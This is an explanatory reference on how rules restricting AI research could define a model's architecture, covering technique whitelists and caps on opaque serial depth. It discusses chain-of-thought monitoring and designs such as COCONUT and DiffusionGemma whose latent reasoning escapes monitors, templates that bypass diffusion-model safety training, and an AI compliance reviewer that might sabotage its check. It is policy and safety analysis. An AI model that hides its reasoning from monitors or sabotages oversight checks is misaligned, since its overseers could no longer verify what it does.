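# What counts as a model architecture in rules that restrict AI research

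## What a language model is made of, and why some rules would fix its design

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible continuation is. The result depends on the model's architecture, which is its design apart from what it has learned, and its weights (or parameters), which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The recipe is everything about how the developer trains the model, from the choice of data to the length of training.

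Some proposals for controlling AI development would restrict the architecture directly. A technique whitelist would confine regulated training runs to a list of approved methods. A cap on opaque serial depth would limit the length of the chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through a step that people can read. These rules need a line between a model's design and its training recipe, and a test for whether two designs are the same, but engineers have never had to agree on either.

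### One sentence through a transformer

All current frontier models (the most capable ones) use an architecture called the transformer, according to *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Suppose such a model has to predict what comes after "The ferry was late because it had lost an".

The tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary of, say, 50,000 entries. Common words usually have their own token, while "ferry" might be split into "fer" and "ry", which would make ten tokens in this example. The tokenizer is ordinary software that the developer prepares before training the model, and it doesn't use the model's weights. An embedding table then replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. The length of that list is the model's width. The ten vectors then pass through a stack of layers,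 each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

Attention moves information between positions. Three learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. To update the vector for "it", the model multiplies the query for "it" with the key of every token up to that point, which gives one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one, and the model adds up the values in those proportions. In symbols, the result is

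softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. If the tokens for "ferry" get a large share, information about the ferry ends up in the vector for "it". A mask excludes later tokens, since those are what the model has to predict. Each layer usually runs several dozen of these calculations side by side, the attention heads, each with smaller matrices of its own. The scores by themselves carry little information about word order, so the design also needs some method for encoding positions.

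The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that widens it, often fourfold, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that brings it back to 4,096 numbers. The attention and feed-forward parts both add their output to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, and a normalization step keeps the numbers in a workable range. A layer whose output is zero therefore leaves the vector unchanged, which makes it possible to insert new layers into a finished model without disturbing it.

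After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector for the final token, "an", into 50,000 scores, and softmax turns these into probabilities. "Engine" might get 0.25 and "hour" 0.1. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

The sizes determine the number of weights. At width *w*, attention needs about 4*w*² weights per layer and the feed-forward part needs about 8*w*². A layer of width 4,096 therefore has about 200 million weights, and 32 such layers have about 6.4 billion, not counting the embedding table and the output matrix.

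### How training sets the weights

Training starts from random weights. In pre-training, the long first phase, the model processes a very large body of text, and at each position the loss measures how badly it predicted the next token. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is 1.39, and if it was 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Backpropagation calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The optimizer uses these calculations to adjust the weights, and the learning rate sets how large the adjustments are. In post-training, which is usually shorter, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, or rewards it for answers that score well, so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests and reasons at length. Post-training changes the weights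 but normally not the design.

Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses and training does not adjust. The learning rate is clearly part of the training recipe, while most people would call the number of layers part of the design. The term therefore covers settings on both sides of the line that a regulator would have to draw between design and recipe.

The size of a training run, in single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOP), follows from a rule of thumb:

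training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working the errors back through the model takes about four more, for a total of six. Training the 6.4-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 6.4 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹², or about 7.7 × 10²² FLOP. This estimate leaves out the computation for attention scores, which grows with the length of the text. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, only those weights count.

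### Reasons for fixing a design

One reason is that safety evidence may no longer apply if the design changes. Much current oversight relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) examines how a developer could argue from monitoring this text that a system is safe enough to use, and concludes that the most advanced AIs would "have to keep looking like LLMs". The requirement is not quite absolute, since the paper also considers training a second model to translate less readable reasoning into text.

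Diffusion language models fill in the positions of an answer over several passes, in no fixed order, whereas ordinary models write from left to right. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, found that the middle of a diffusion model's answer matters more for safety than its opening words. So they designed a new training method that steers the middle of the answer towards a refusal, and tested it against eight kinds of attack. According to *A2D* (2025), safety training has advanced for left-to-right models but remains largely unexplored for diffusion models, and carefully designed text templates can reliably get around it. This is good evidence that a large change in how a model produces text can stop existing safety methods from working, but not that adding a few layers would. Even if the architecture stays the same, old safety evidence may no longer hold, because further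 training on different data can change a model's behaviour.

A second reason to fix a model's design is that AI systems could do the designing themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system improving its own architecture, training process or code, then using the improved version to make further improvements. Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, though people still chose the research problems and the company had not reached full self-improvement. Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu has called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

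How much this speeds up progress is disputed. The evaluation organization METR spent 11 weeks studying the question at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. In contrast, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) uses public records to track algorithmic efficiency on seven problems, including file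 compression and training a small language model, and finds no clear acceleration. The two results are compatible if the gains are mostly inside companies or mostly in engineering.

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proposes designs, runs experiments and analyses the results. It produced 105 new linear-attention architectures (substitutes for the attention described above that need less computation) that beat the previous best. The top one outscored DeltaNet, an established human design, by 0.97 points, nearly three times the gain from recent human improvements. Reviewers would struggle to keep up with that rate if they had to judge the safety of each new design from scratch. Checking a design against an approved one is much less work. However, the same system also made discoveries in training data and learning algorithms, and that work could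 continue under a rule that fixed only the architecture.

Proposals for legislation now include limits on such loops. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for a law on frontier AI. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

The third reason is that limits on computation become less effective as methods improve, because better methods extract more capability from the same number of operations. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about thirteen times the worked example above. They would also stop some research for this reason, and they give the transformer as an example of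 a past advance of this kind. They expect more such advances because people learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

This argument also applies to improvements that an architecture rule would not cover, such as a better optimizer or cleaner data, which yield more capability per operation. The draft agreement therefore restricts research based on its effect, whether or not the research changes the design. Anthropic describes leaps such as the transformer as rare and years apart, and most other progress as incremental. Fixing the design would block the leaps and an unknown share of the incremental progress.

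The reasons for fixing a design also appeal to different people. Keeping a design for its safety evidence makes sense only to someone who thinks that evidence is worth something. Scher and colleagues think it is worth little, because in their view today's training methods fail to produce reliably aligned systems, and the inner workings of those systems are effectively opaque. They want to restrict new methods to gain time. A regulator with that aim can allow a harmless design change that a regulator protecting old test results would want to examine.

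### What "architecture" means in the literature

Textbooks and research papers do not settle what "architecture" covers. The glossary of a university textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Humans at the Heart of Algorithms*, defines "neural-network architecture" as the number, types and sizes of the layers. Under that definition, widening one layer changes the architecture.

One might expect more precision from architecture search, the field that automates the design of neural networks, since a search program needs to know what it may vary. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey that draws on some 1,000 papers, do separate the pieces cleanly. They take a dataset and a training pipeline as given and look for the architecture *a* that minimizes

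L_val(*w*\*(*a*), *a*), where *w*\*(*a*) = argmin_*w* L_train(*w*, *a*)

For each candidate design, an architecture search finds the weights *w* that give the lowest loss on the training data, then chooses the design whose trained version has the lowest loss on data held back for checking. It treats architecture, weights and recipe as separate things. The architecture is typically a graph, a diagram of operations and the connections between them.

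The survey does not clearly separate architecture from hyperparameters. Some searches keep the graph fixed and vary only sizes, such as depth (the number of layers) and width. White and colleagues say in a footnote that, strictly speaking, these searches might count as hyperparameter tuning and not as architecture search. But they also count as architecture search one that varies the number of layers, the width and the number of attention heads in a transformer. They list the choice of normalization as a typical hyperparameter, along with the learning rate, but also include it among the operations that label their graphs.

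Other authors define the boundary differently. *Searching Toward Pareto-Optimal Device-Aware Neural Architectures* (2018) counts depth and width as part of a network's structure. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), an earlier survey with the same main title as the one by White and colleagues, uses "macro-architecture" for the number of repeated building blocks and how they connect. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) instead treats "transformer" as a topology fixed in advance, within which the designer can still choose the number of heads and whether normalization comes before or after each part of a layer. But moving the normalization step changes the connections in the graph, so two models with the same "topology" in this sense can have different diagrams.

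This disagreement matters little to researchers, who can state what they varied. But a legal text that says only "the same architecture" would be open to the same disagreement.

### Four working definitions

The four definitions in the table are this reference's own. No statute or textbook states them in this form, though each of the first three resembles definitions in the literature above. The last column applies them to an easy case, the model of width 4,096 with 32 layers and the same model with 40.

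| Definition | Two models share an architecture if... | 32 layers and 40 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Family | they belong to the same named design family, such as the transformer | Same |
| Graph | the same operations connect in the same way, whatever their sizes | Same |
| Shape | the graph and all sizes match, including layers, widths, number of experts and vocabulary | Different |
| Full-function | everything except the weights that fixes the mapping from input text to output probabilities matches | Different |

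(Experts are parallel feed-forward parts, of which each token uses only a few.)

Under the graph definition, whether adding layers changes the architecture depends on how the graph is drawn. The diagram here shows the repeated layer once and treats the number of repeats as a size, so the 40-layer model has the same graph as the 32-layer one. If every layer were drawn separately, the 40-layer model would have eight more blocks and therefore a different graph, and the graph definition would give the same answer as the shape definition on every question of depth.

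Each definition is stricter than the one above it. Moving the normalization step keeps a model in the transformer family but changes its graph. Switching to a different tokenizer with the same vocabulary size keeps the shape, but the same text enters the model as different tokens, so under the full-function definition the architecture is new. The family definition is loose. Diffusion language models are commonly transformers with the mask on later tokens removed, so a rule that approved "transformers" would allow them, along with the safety problems that Xie and colleagues had to solve afresh.

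Even in the easy case, the eight extra layers increase the weights in the stack by a quarter, from 6.4 to about 8 billion, and the training FLOP for the same text by about as much. Under the family and graph definitions, a developer could make this change without asking anyone. But the extra layers also lengthen the forward pass, the computation that produces each token and that no monitor can read. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* describes a kind of safety case that has to establish that a model cannot cause a catastrophe within a single forward pass, and tests on the 32-layer model would not establish that for the 40-layer one.

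## Position one: approve a list of techniques

A regulator can avoid choosing among the four definitions by listing the methods developers may use and prohibiting all others. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) take this approach in a draft agreement published in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would aim to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until it is safe to do so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

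The draft defines "methods used to create frontier models" to include architectures, optimizers, tokenizer methods, data curation, data generation, parallelism strategies (ways of dividing the work among chips) and training algorithms. With this list, a regulator doesn't have to decide whether a method belongs to the architecture or the recipe. For example, a new tokenizer can count as architecture under one of the shape and full-function definitions and not the other, but the draft covers it either way because it lists tokenizer methods separately.

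The clause that defines the AI Technique Whitelist mentions only "approved AI methods and techniques" and does not cite the longer definition. The two presumably have the same scope, but a final treaty would have to state this.

### How a training run gets approved

The draft sorts training runs by size. The table's second column converts the limits into amounts of text for a 7-billion-parameter model, using an estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

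| Training FLOP | Tokens at 7 billion parameters | New model | Further training of a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Up to 238 billion | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²³ | 238 billion to 2.4 trillion | Approval, listed techniques only | Approval, listed techniques only |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | 2.4 to 24 trillion | Approval, listed techniques only | Prohibited |
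| Above 10²⁴ | Over 24 trillion | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The limit for further training (post-training) is lower because of models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. Governments cannot recall weights that developers have released openly, but they can try to stop anyone from making large changes to them. The draft therefore treats any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

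Suppose a company wants to train the 6.4-billion-parameter model from the first section on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.7 × 10²² FLOP. It first reports the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff, with all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors representing the United States and China come to the facility and check that the code uses only techniques on the whitelist. Both countries' inspectors must approve in writing, and either side can demand changes. During training, the company hands over saved copies of the model on request, and the technical body can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities. The company may also make "small modifications" from a set that the body approved in advance, and it reports each one it uses.

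The technical body writes the whitelist and can change it, but the United States and China each hold a veto. In an emergency, the head of the body can immediately change the FLOP thresholds or the boundaries of restricted research for thirty days. The draft does not extend this power to the whitelist. If a listed technique turned out to be dangerous, the body would have to pause the runs that used it while the two governments considered removing it.

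The 2026 versions do not change the scheme. The July 2026 conference paper keeps the thresholds of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and refers readers to the full text for the treaty articles. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, repeats all three limits and describes the on-site inspectors but omits the whitelist.

### The case for a list

The main alternative is to ban research that makes AI more capable. A treaty draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes this approach. Article VIII of this draft restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would raise capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". It also restricts research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Article II defines frontier methods in the same way as the November draft, but has no whitelist among its definitions.

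To apply such a ban, an official has to judge whether an idea would improve something, often before anyone has tried it. Checking code against a list of approved techniques is easier. The list also covers inventions nobody foresaw, because anything not on it is forbidden by default.

The November draft combines a list with a narrower research ban. The ban covers training methods that would significantly increase capabilities or dramatically reduce the computation needed to develop advanced AI, along with research that would undermine verification. The book's draft would restrict research on a new form of attention even if its only effect were to halve the computation needed to answer questions. Under the November draft, researchers could probably study it freely, but nobody could use it in a training run above 10²² FLOP until the technical body had listed it.

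The best argument for a list is that inspectors could catch a new method when it is used on a large cluster, even if they missed the early research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) for about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a large cluster, which inspectors would be monitoring under the agreement. A secret laboratory that had found a better method would be tempted to use it there, and a review of the training code could then expose the research behind it.

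This seems right for a company or research group that depends on declared data centers, but, as Scher acknowledges, it doesn't hold for a government with a large secret data center.

### How finely to describe a technique

The draft gives no sample entry for the list in its definitions or its article on training, and how restrictive the list would be depends almost entirely on how specific its entries are. An entry that was just "transformer" would be as loose as the family definition. If each entry fixed every width and layer count, as under the shape definition, a developer would need a new approval to go from 32 layers to 40. A workable entry would probably be close to the graph definition, with one diagram of operations and a permitted range for each size. The recipe raises the same problem, since an entry for an optimizer would have to specify whether it covers every learning rate.

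Data methods are even harder to list, because two companies can both filter web pages with a classifier and end up with very different training sets, depending on what each trained its classifier to select. Scher expects that improvements in data may be hard to define in an agreement, and suggests cruder substitutes such as a limit on the amount of AI-generated text. A regulator who uses a list to avoid drawing a line between architecture and recipe therefore has to describe the whole recipe.

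A list that approves techniques one by one may also allow new combinations of them. Attention, layer normalization and the practice of adding each part's output to its input were all in use before 2017, when researchers at Google combined them in the transformer and dropped the word-by-word processing of earlier language models. A 2016 list that named these parts individually might have allowed most of the transformer, the standard example of the kind of leap the draft is meant to prevent. Approving whole designs would solve this but require a long list, because twenty optional techniques, each either used or not, give more than a million combinations.

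Companies would also have to reveal unpublished methods to get them listed, and some inspectors would represent a rival power. One remedy in Scher's catalog of 28 verification mechanisms is to have an AI system read the code and report only what is relevant to compliance, for example that a program contains a novel training algorithm. Outside inspectors would then need to verify that the review took place every time, that nobody had tricked the AI system, and that the system was not trying to sabotage the check.

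### When a modification is small

The draft does not define "small modifications", but the company doesn't have to interpret the term during a run because the technical body approves a list of specific modifications beforehand. The list might allow the company to lower the learning rate if the loss jumps, or to skip a corrupted batch of data. If something unexpected happens, the company has to stop and ask the technical body.

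The body still needs a basis for deciding which techniques go on the list, and the obvious measures of how big a change is conflict. Removing the mask that hides later tokens takes only a few lines of code, but it changes how information flows through the whole model. Adding layers is also a short edit, but it makes the model larger. A new learning rate adds no weights and doesn't change the design, but it can determine whether a training run succeeds.

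The regulator cares about how a change affects the finished model's capabilities, but that is the hardest measure to apply in advance. Scher notes that the field has no strong basis for predicting how changes in the inputs to AI development affect what a model can do. The regulator could instead approve only changes that developers have made many times before with known results. This cautious rule would favor changes to the training recipe over changes to the architecture, because developers routinely adjust learning rates during a run and seldom alter the architecture.

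### Design changes that leave the weights alone

The definition of frontier methods covers architectures, but it excludes methods that "do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". Some changes fit both the definition and the exclusion. For example, an engineer could run the middle eight layers of the 32-layer model twice. Each token would then pass through 40 layers, but the model's 6.4 billion weights would not change. This is a new architecture under the shape and full-function definitions, yet the draft's exclusion covers it, just as it covers a new prompt. The same conflict arises if an engineer changes how many experts each token uses, or limits attention to the most recent tokens.

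The whitelist applies only to training runs, which the draft defines as processes that optimize a model's parameters. It would therefore not cover an engineer who rewires a finished model without training it, even if a court decided that the change counted as architecture. The engineer would have no run to report, so no inspector would read the code.

The research ban might close part of this gap. Its commentary includes advances in inference (the use of a finished model), although the article itself refers to training methods. The authors also foresee that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better, and they want the technical body to track such gains and adjust the thresholds if needed. Both measures would work slowly, and neither requires anyone to report a particular design change.

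One possible reply is that the gap is tolerable while existing models are weak. *The Closing Window* (2026), a later paper based on the draft, would permit people to run existing systems because these are not catastrophically dangerous. It warns that if anyone trained dangerous models, governments would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running them, which might be prohibitively difficult. The reply is reasonable for a regulator who wants to gain time. It does not help a regulator who wants old safety tests to remain valid, because running eight layers twice lengthens the hidden computation behind each token by a quarter.

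A stricter rule, included in Scher's catalog, would restrict AI chips to running only approved models. To catch the doubled layers, the approval would have to cover both the weights and the program that runs them, which amounts to adopting the full-function definition. Chips would also need a reliable way to prove which model they were running. The closest precedent, software that tries to prevent unauthorized copying of films and music, has a poor record.

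### What a developer can do below the threshold

A 7-billion-parameter model reaches the monitored threshold after

10²² / (6 × 7 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.38 × 10¹¹ tokens

or about 238 billion. That is 34 tokens per parameter. A common rule of thumb for getting the most out of a given amount of computation is about 20, which here means 140 billion tokens and 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. So a developer could give a 7-billion-parameter model of any design a full training run without asking anyone.

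A well-funded university laboratory could afford the hardware. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft estimates that it would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so its owner could complete around fifty such runs a year. The draft sets the threshold where it does partly because models trained at that scale had so far appeared innocuous, and it acknowledges that new methods could change this.

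The research ban still applies below the threshold. Someone who trained fifty models to find a much better general-purpose design could be breaking it, even if no single run needed approval. The draft also counts "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" as training runs. If the fifty models made up one search, their combined training compute would be 5 × 10²³ FLOP and the developer would need approval. But the developer could argue that a search over new kinds of attention is an architecture search, not a hyperparameter search. The need for approval would then depend on the distinction between architecture and other settings, which the draft avoids in its list of methods.

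Converting a finished model unnoticed is even easier. Replacing the attention mechanism of a 7-billion-parameter model and training it on another 20 billion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the monitored threshold. The same conversion on a model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token would take 2.4 × 10²² FLOP and need approval. In practice, a whitelist would govern the redesign of large models, while only the research ban would restrict changes to small ones.

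### Objections to the agreement and the authors' replies

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware in the long run, and that channeling AI's development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities. Scher and colleagues accept the first claim, so they would restrict research as well as hardware. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has since suggested that the computation needed to match existing models may fall much faster.

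The disagreement is about how much a ban would slow research. Scher guesses that making the work illegal would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most researchers obey the law and investors would leave. The paper calls this figure speculative. If it is roughly right, the thresholds could stay useful for a long time. If many researchers carried on abroad or in secret, the technical body would have to keep lowering the thresholds.

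Another objection is that the agreement merely sets up a committee to decide which research is dangerous, and that the committee would come under heavy pressure to be lenient. The agreement's drafters have conceded that they lack good answers about the details of the research ban, and Scher's 2026 paper leaves open which research to prohibit. The whitelist is better protected against this pressure because either superpower can veto an addition. But either can also veto a removal, which would keep a technique on the list after the other has come to think it dangerous. Vetoes could also delay designs that would make models easier to oversee.

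In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. The proposed methods included whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and inspectors stationed inside companies, and they depend on few people being able to do the research. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and anyone with the weights and some chips can copy them. Scher expects that once AI systems are good enough at this work, a covert project will need only computing power, which makes secret data centers the hardest problem. Reviews of training code would still work at declared clusters, because inspectors can recognize an unlisted method whether a person or a machine invented it.

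## Position two: limit a measurable property of the design

A whitelist that applies only to training runs would not cover an engineer who takes a trained model and runs eight of its layers twice. A regulator worried about hidden reasoning could instead cap how much reasoning a model can do before it has to output text. Developers could then use any design that stays under the cap, and the regulator would not have to decide whether two designs are the same.

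The case for such a cap comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and across to later positions, but it can return to the first layer only as a token. If a problem takes more successive steps than one pass through the layers allows, the model has to put some of its reasoning into text, where a monitor can read it. A design that feeds internal vectors back to the first layer removes this constraint.

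In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind give a method for calculating opaque serial depth, the longest computation a model can carry out without a readable step.

### From a network to a number

Brown-Cohen and colleagues redraw the network as a circuit, a diagram of simple operations called gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. Each gate takes one step, and gates that do not depend on each other's results can run at the same time. Counting layers would be simpler, but engineers do not agree on what a layer is. Some would count a normalization step as a separate layer, for instance.

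Adding eight numbers therefore takes three steps, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up. Multiplying a vector of 4,096 numbers by a matrix takes 13 steps, one for the multiplications and 12 for the sums, however many rows the matrix has. So depth measures how many steps must happen one after another, and a model can do far more work per token without becoming much deeper.

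Many circuits compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one:

Depth(*f*) = min_*C* max_*P* length(*P*)

Here *C* ranges over the circuits that compute the model's function *f*, and *P* over the paths through each circuit from input to output. The size of the circuit may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Without that limit, a table with the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit for any model.

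The last step is to mark the points in the computation that people can read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. A 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 forward passes, which together form one very deep circuit. But each pass depends only on the tokens before it, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single pass.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, so the researchers calculate upper bounds by counting the steps in a circuit that follows the model's code. Their smallest example is Gemma 3 1B, one of Google's open-weight models. Of its 26 layers, 22 attend only to the latest 512 tokens and take 169 steps each. The other four attend to the whole text and take 151 + 2 log₂ *T* steps each, where *T* is the number of tokens. At the maximum of 32,768 tokens this comes to 181. The embedding, the final normalization and the output matrix add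 48, so the total is

22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490

Doubling the text length would add only eight steps. Counting by hand can take hours, so the researchers also released a calculator that reads a model's code and produces a bound in seconds. The table gives both bounds at each model's maximum text length.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
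| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The calculator's figures are about 28% higher because it misses shortcuts that a person would notice.

### Redwood Research's rules for what is readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which points are readable, and they expect this to require significant judgment. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, have tried to replace most of that judgment with rules. They call their version NLS depth, where NLS stands for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated.

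A point in the computation counts as rooted in natural language if it meets three conditions. First, pre-training must have taught the model to imitate human-understandable material at that point, such as prose, code or images. Second, the model may output only tokens that got their meaning from that pre-training, apart from a few markers such as the one that ends a text. Third, the developer must not have modified the model to treat the tokens as a code for some other kind of data. The team notes that these conditions rule out training that passes error signals back through the tokens as if they were continuous quantities. Small adjustments of that kind could give a token a meaning that helps the next step of the calculation but has nothing to do with language.

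The team also allows more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and caps the circuit at 10²⁶ of them. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, width *d* and a text of *S* tokens, the result is roughly

NLS depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. The 32-layer model of width 4,096 from the first section has a depth of 32 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 2,560 on a text of 32,768 tokens. With 40 layers the depth is 3,200, and running eight of the 32 layers twice gives the same figure. A depth limit would therefore treat these two changes alike, although the second leaves every weight untouched. Doubling the width instead would roughly quadruple the weights in the stack and raise the depth by only 5%, to 2,688.

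A regulator can determine a model's NLS depth before training starts, because it depends on the planned architecture, training recipe and deployment settings. Tests of how well people can monitor a model can only be run once the model has been trained, after the developer has already paid for the training.

Models with identical designs can have different depths, depending on the training recipe. Suppose a developer leaves several thousand vocabulary entries unused, then later trains the model to reason in them. Under all four working definitions, this model has the same architecture as one that never uses those entries. But the new tokens don't come from human language, so they don't break up the hidden computation, and the depth grows with every step of reasoning.

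Deployment settings matter because some designs can repeat their layers a variable number of times per token. Sheffield and colleagues would track the greatest depth a developer uses in practice. Training also carries information from a model's output back to its early layers, by adjusting the weights. Their scheme counts these weight updates towards depth only if the system makes them while working on an answer.

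Depth has grown slowly in ordinary models. No open-weight model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and the team would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Across open models, depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights active on each token. Under standard scaling laws, the active weights grow with the square root of training compute, so depth grows with its eighth root. Compute for frontier training runs has increased about fivefold a year, which implies

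5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22

or 22% more depth a year, and a doubling every three to four years. Developers have instead obtained longer reasoning by letting models write more text.

### Designs that reason without text

The designs that worry Redwood Research most would break this trend at once. COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the last layer's output vector straight back into the first layer without choosing a token. If the 32-layer model took 1,000 such steps, its depth would be 2.56 million, about 150 times the 17,000 ceiling. The table includes some of the many other designs Redwood has worked through.

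| Design | What passes from one step to the next | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | Tokens | One forward pass |
| Diffusion with a token-only draft | Draft tokens | One forward pass |
| Mamba and DeltaNets (substitutes for standard attention) | A hidden running summary | Moderately more than one pass |
| Looped transformer | Internal vectors, between loops | One pass × number of loops |
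| Abstract chain of thought | Invented tokens with no human meaning | One pass × number of steps |
| COCONUT | The last layer's vector | One pass × number of steps |

Mamba scores low on this measure because a shallow circuit can compute a mathematically equivalent form of its hidden summary. The measure depends on the function, so it doesn't matter that the software normally updates the summary one token at a time.

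Even a rough cap would separate COCONUT at full scale from today's models. A cap of 100,000, for example, would be about six times the depth of the deepest open model and would leave room for almost nine years of growth at 22% a year. But it would also let the small 32-layer model take 39 hidden steps in a row. A regulator who wanted to stop latent reasoning (reasoning in internal vectors) in models of every size would need another rule, such as a limit on depth relative to a single pass.

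The two groups of researchers disagree about some designs, such as feeding the model a weighted mixture of likely next tokens instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count the mixture as readable, because it consists of tokens and the training has not changed. Redwood counts it as opaque, because pre-training did not include such mixtures. For a chain of 1,000 steps, Redwood's figure for the depth would be about a thousand times the other group's.

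### DiffusionGemma as a hard case

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model built from the same base transformer as the ordinary model Gemma 4 26B A4B. It starts with 256 random tokens and improves them all together in up to 48 passes. Each pass gives the next one a draft that people can read and, for each position, a vector they can't read that blends the likely tokens.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports the depth calculator's results for both models. The bound for Gemma 4 is 21,235 steps. The bound for DiffusionGemma is 608,016 steps (28.6 times as many) if the vectors count as opaque, and 23,571 (1.1 times as many) if they count as readable. The higher figure assumes all 48 passes, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, so its typical depth may be about a third as large. That would still exceed the cap of 100,000,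 so the ruling on the vectors would decide whether DiffusionGemma was legal.

The researchers then tested whether the vectors were readable. When they kept only the tokens with a probability above 3%, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. On 800 user prompts, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled a token at or near the same position in the final answer, even in the first passes. Most of the information in the vectors therefore seems to be guesses about the final text. The model also performed well when they instead kept the top eight tokens at each position, but many of those tokens had no obvious meaning.

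In a separate set of tests, monitors that read the models' output did about equally well on DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the answers ran over many blocks of 256 tokens, and DiffusionGemma writes those blocks one after another, much as an ordinary model writes tokens. Reasoning inside a single block could be harder to follow. When the researchers asked for a number sequence in which "Gold" had to replace any final digit 3, the model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the 3 never appeared in the answer.

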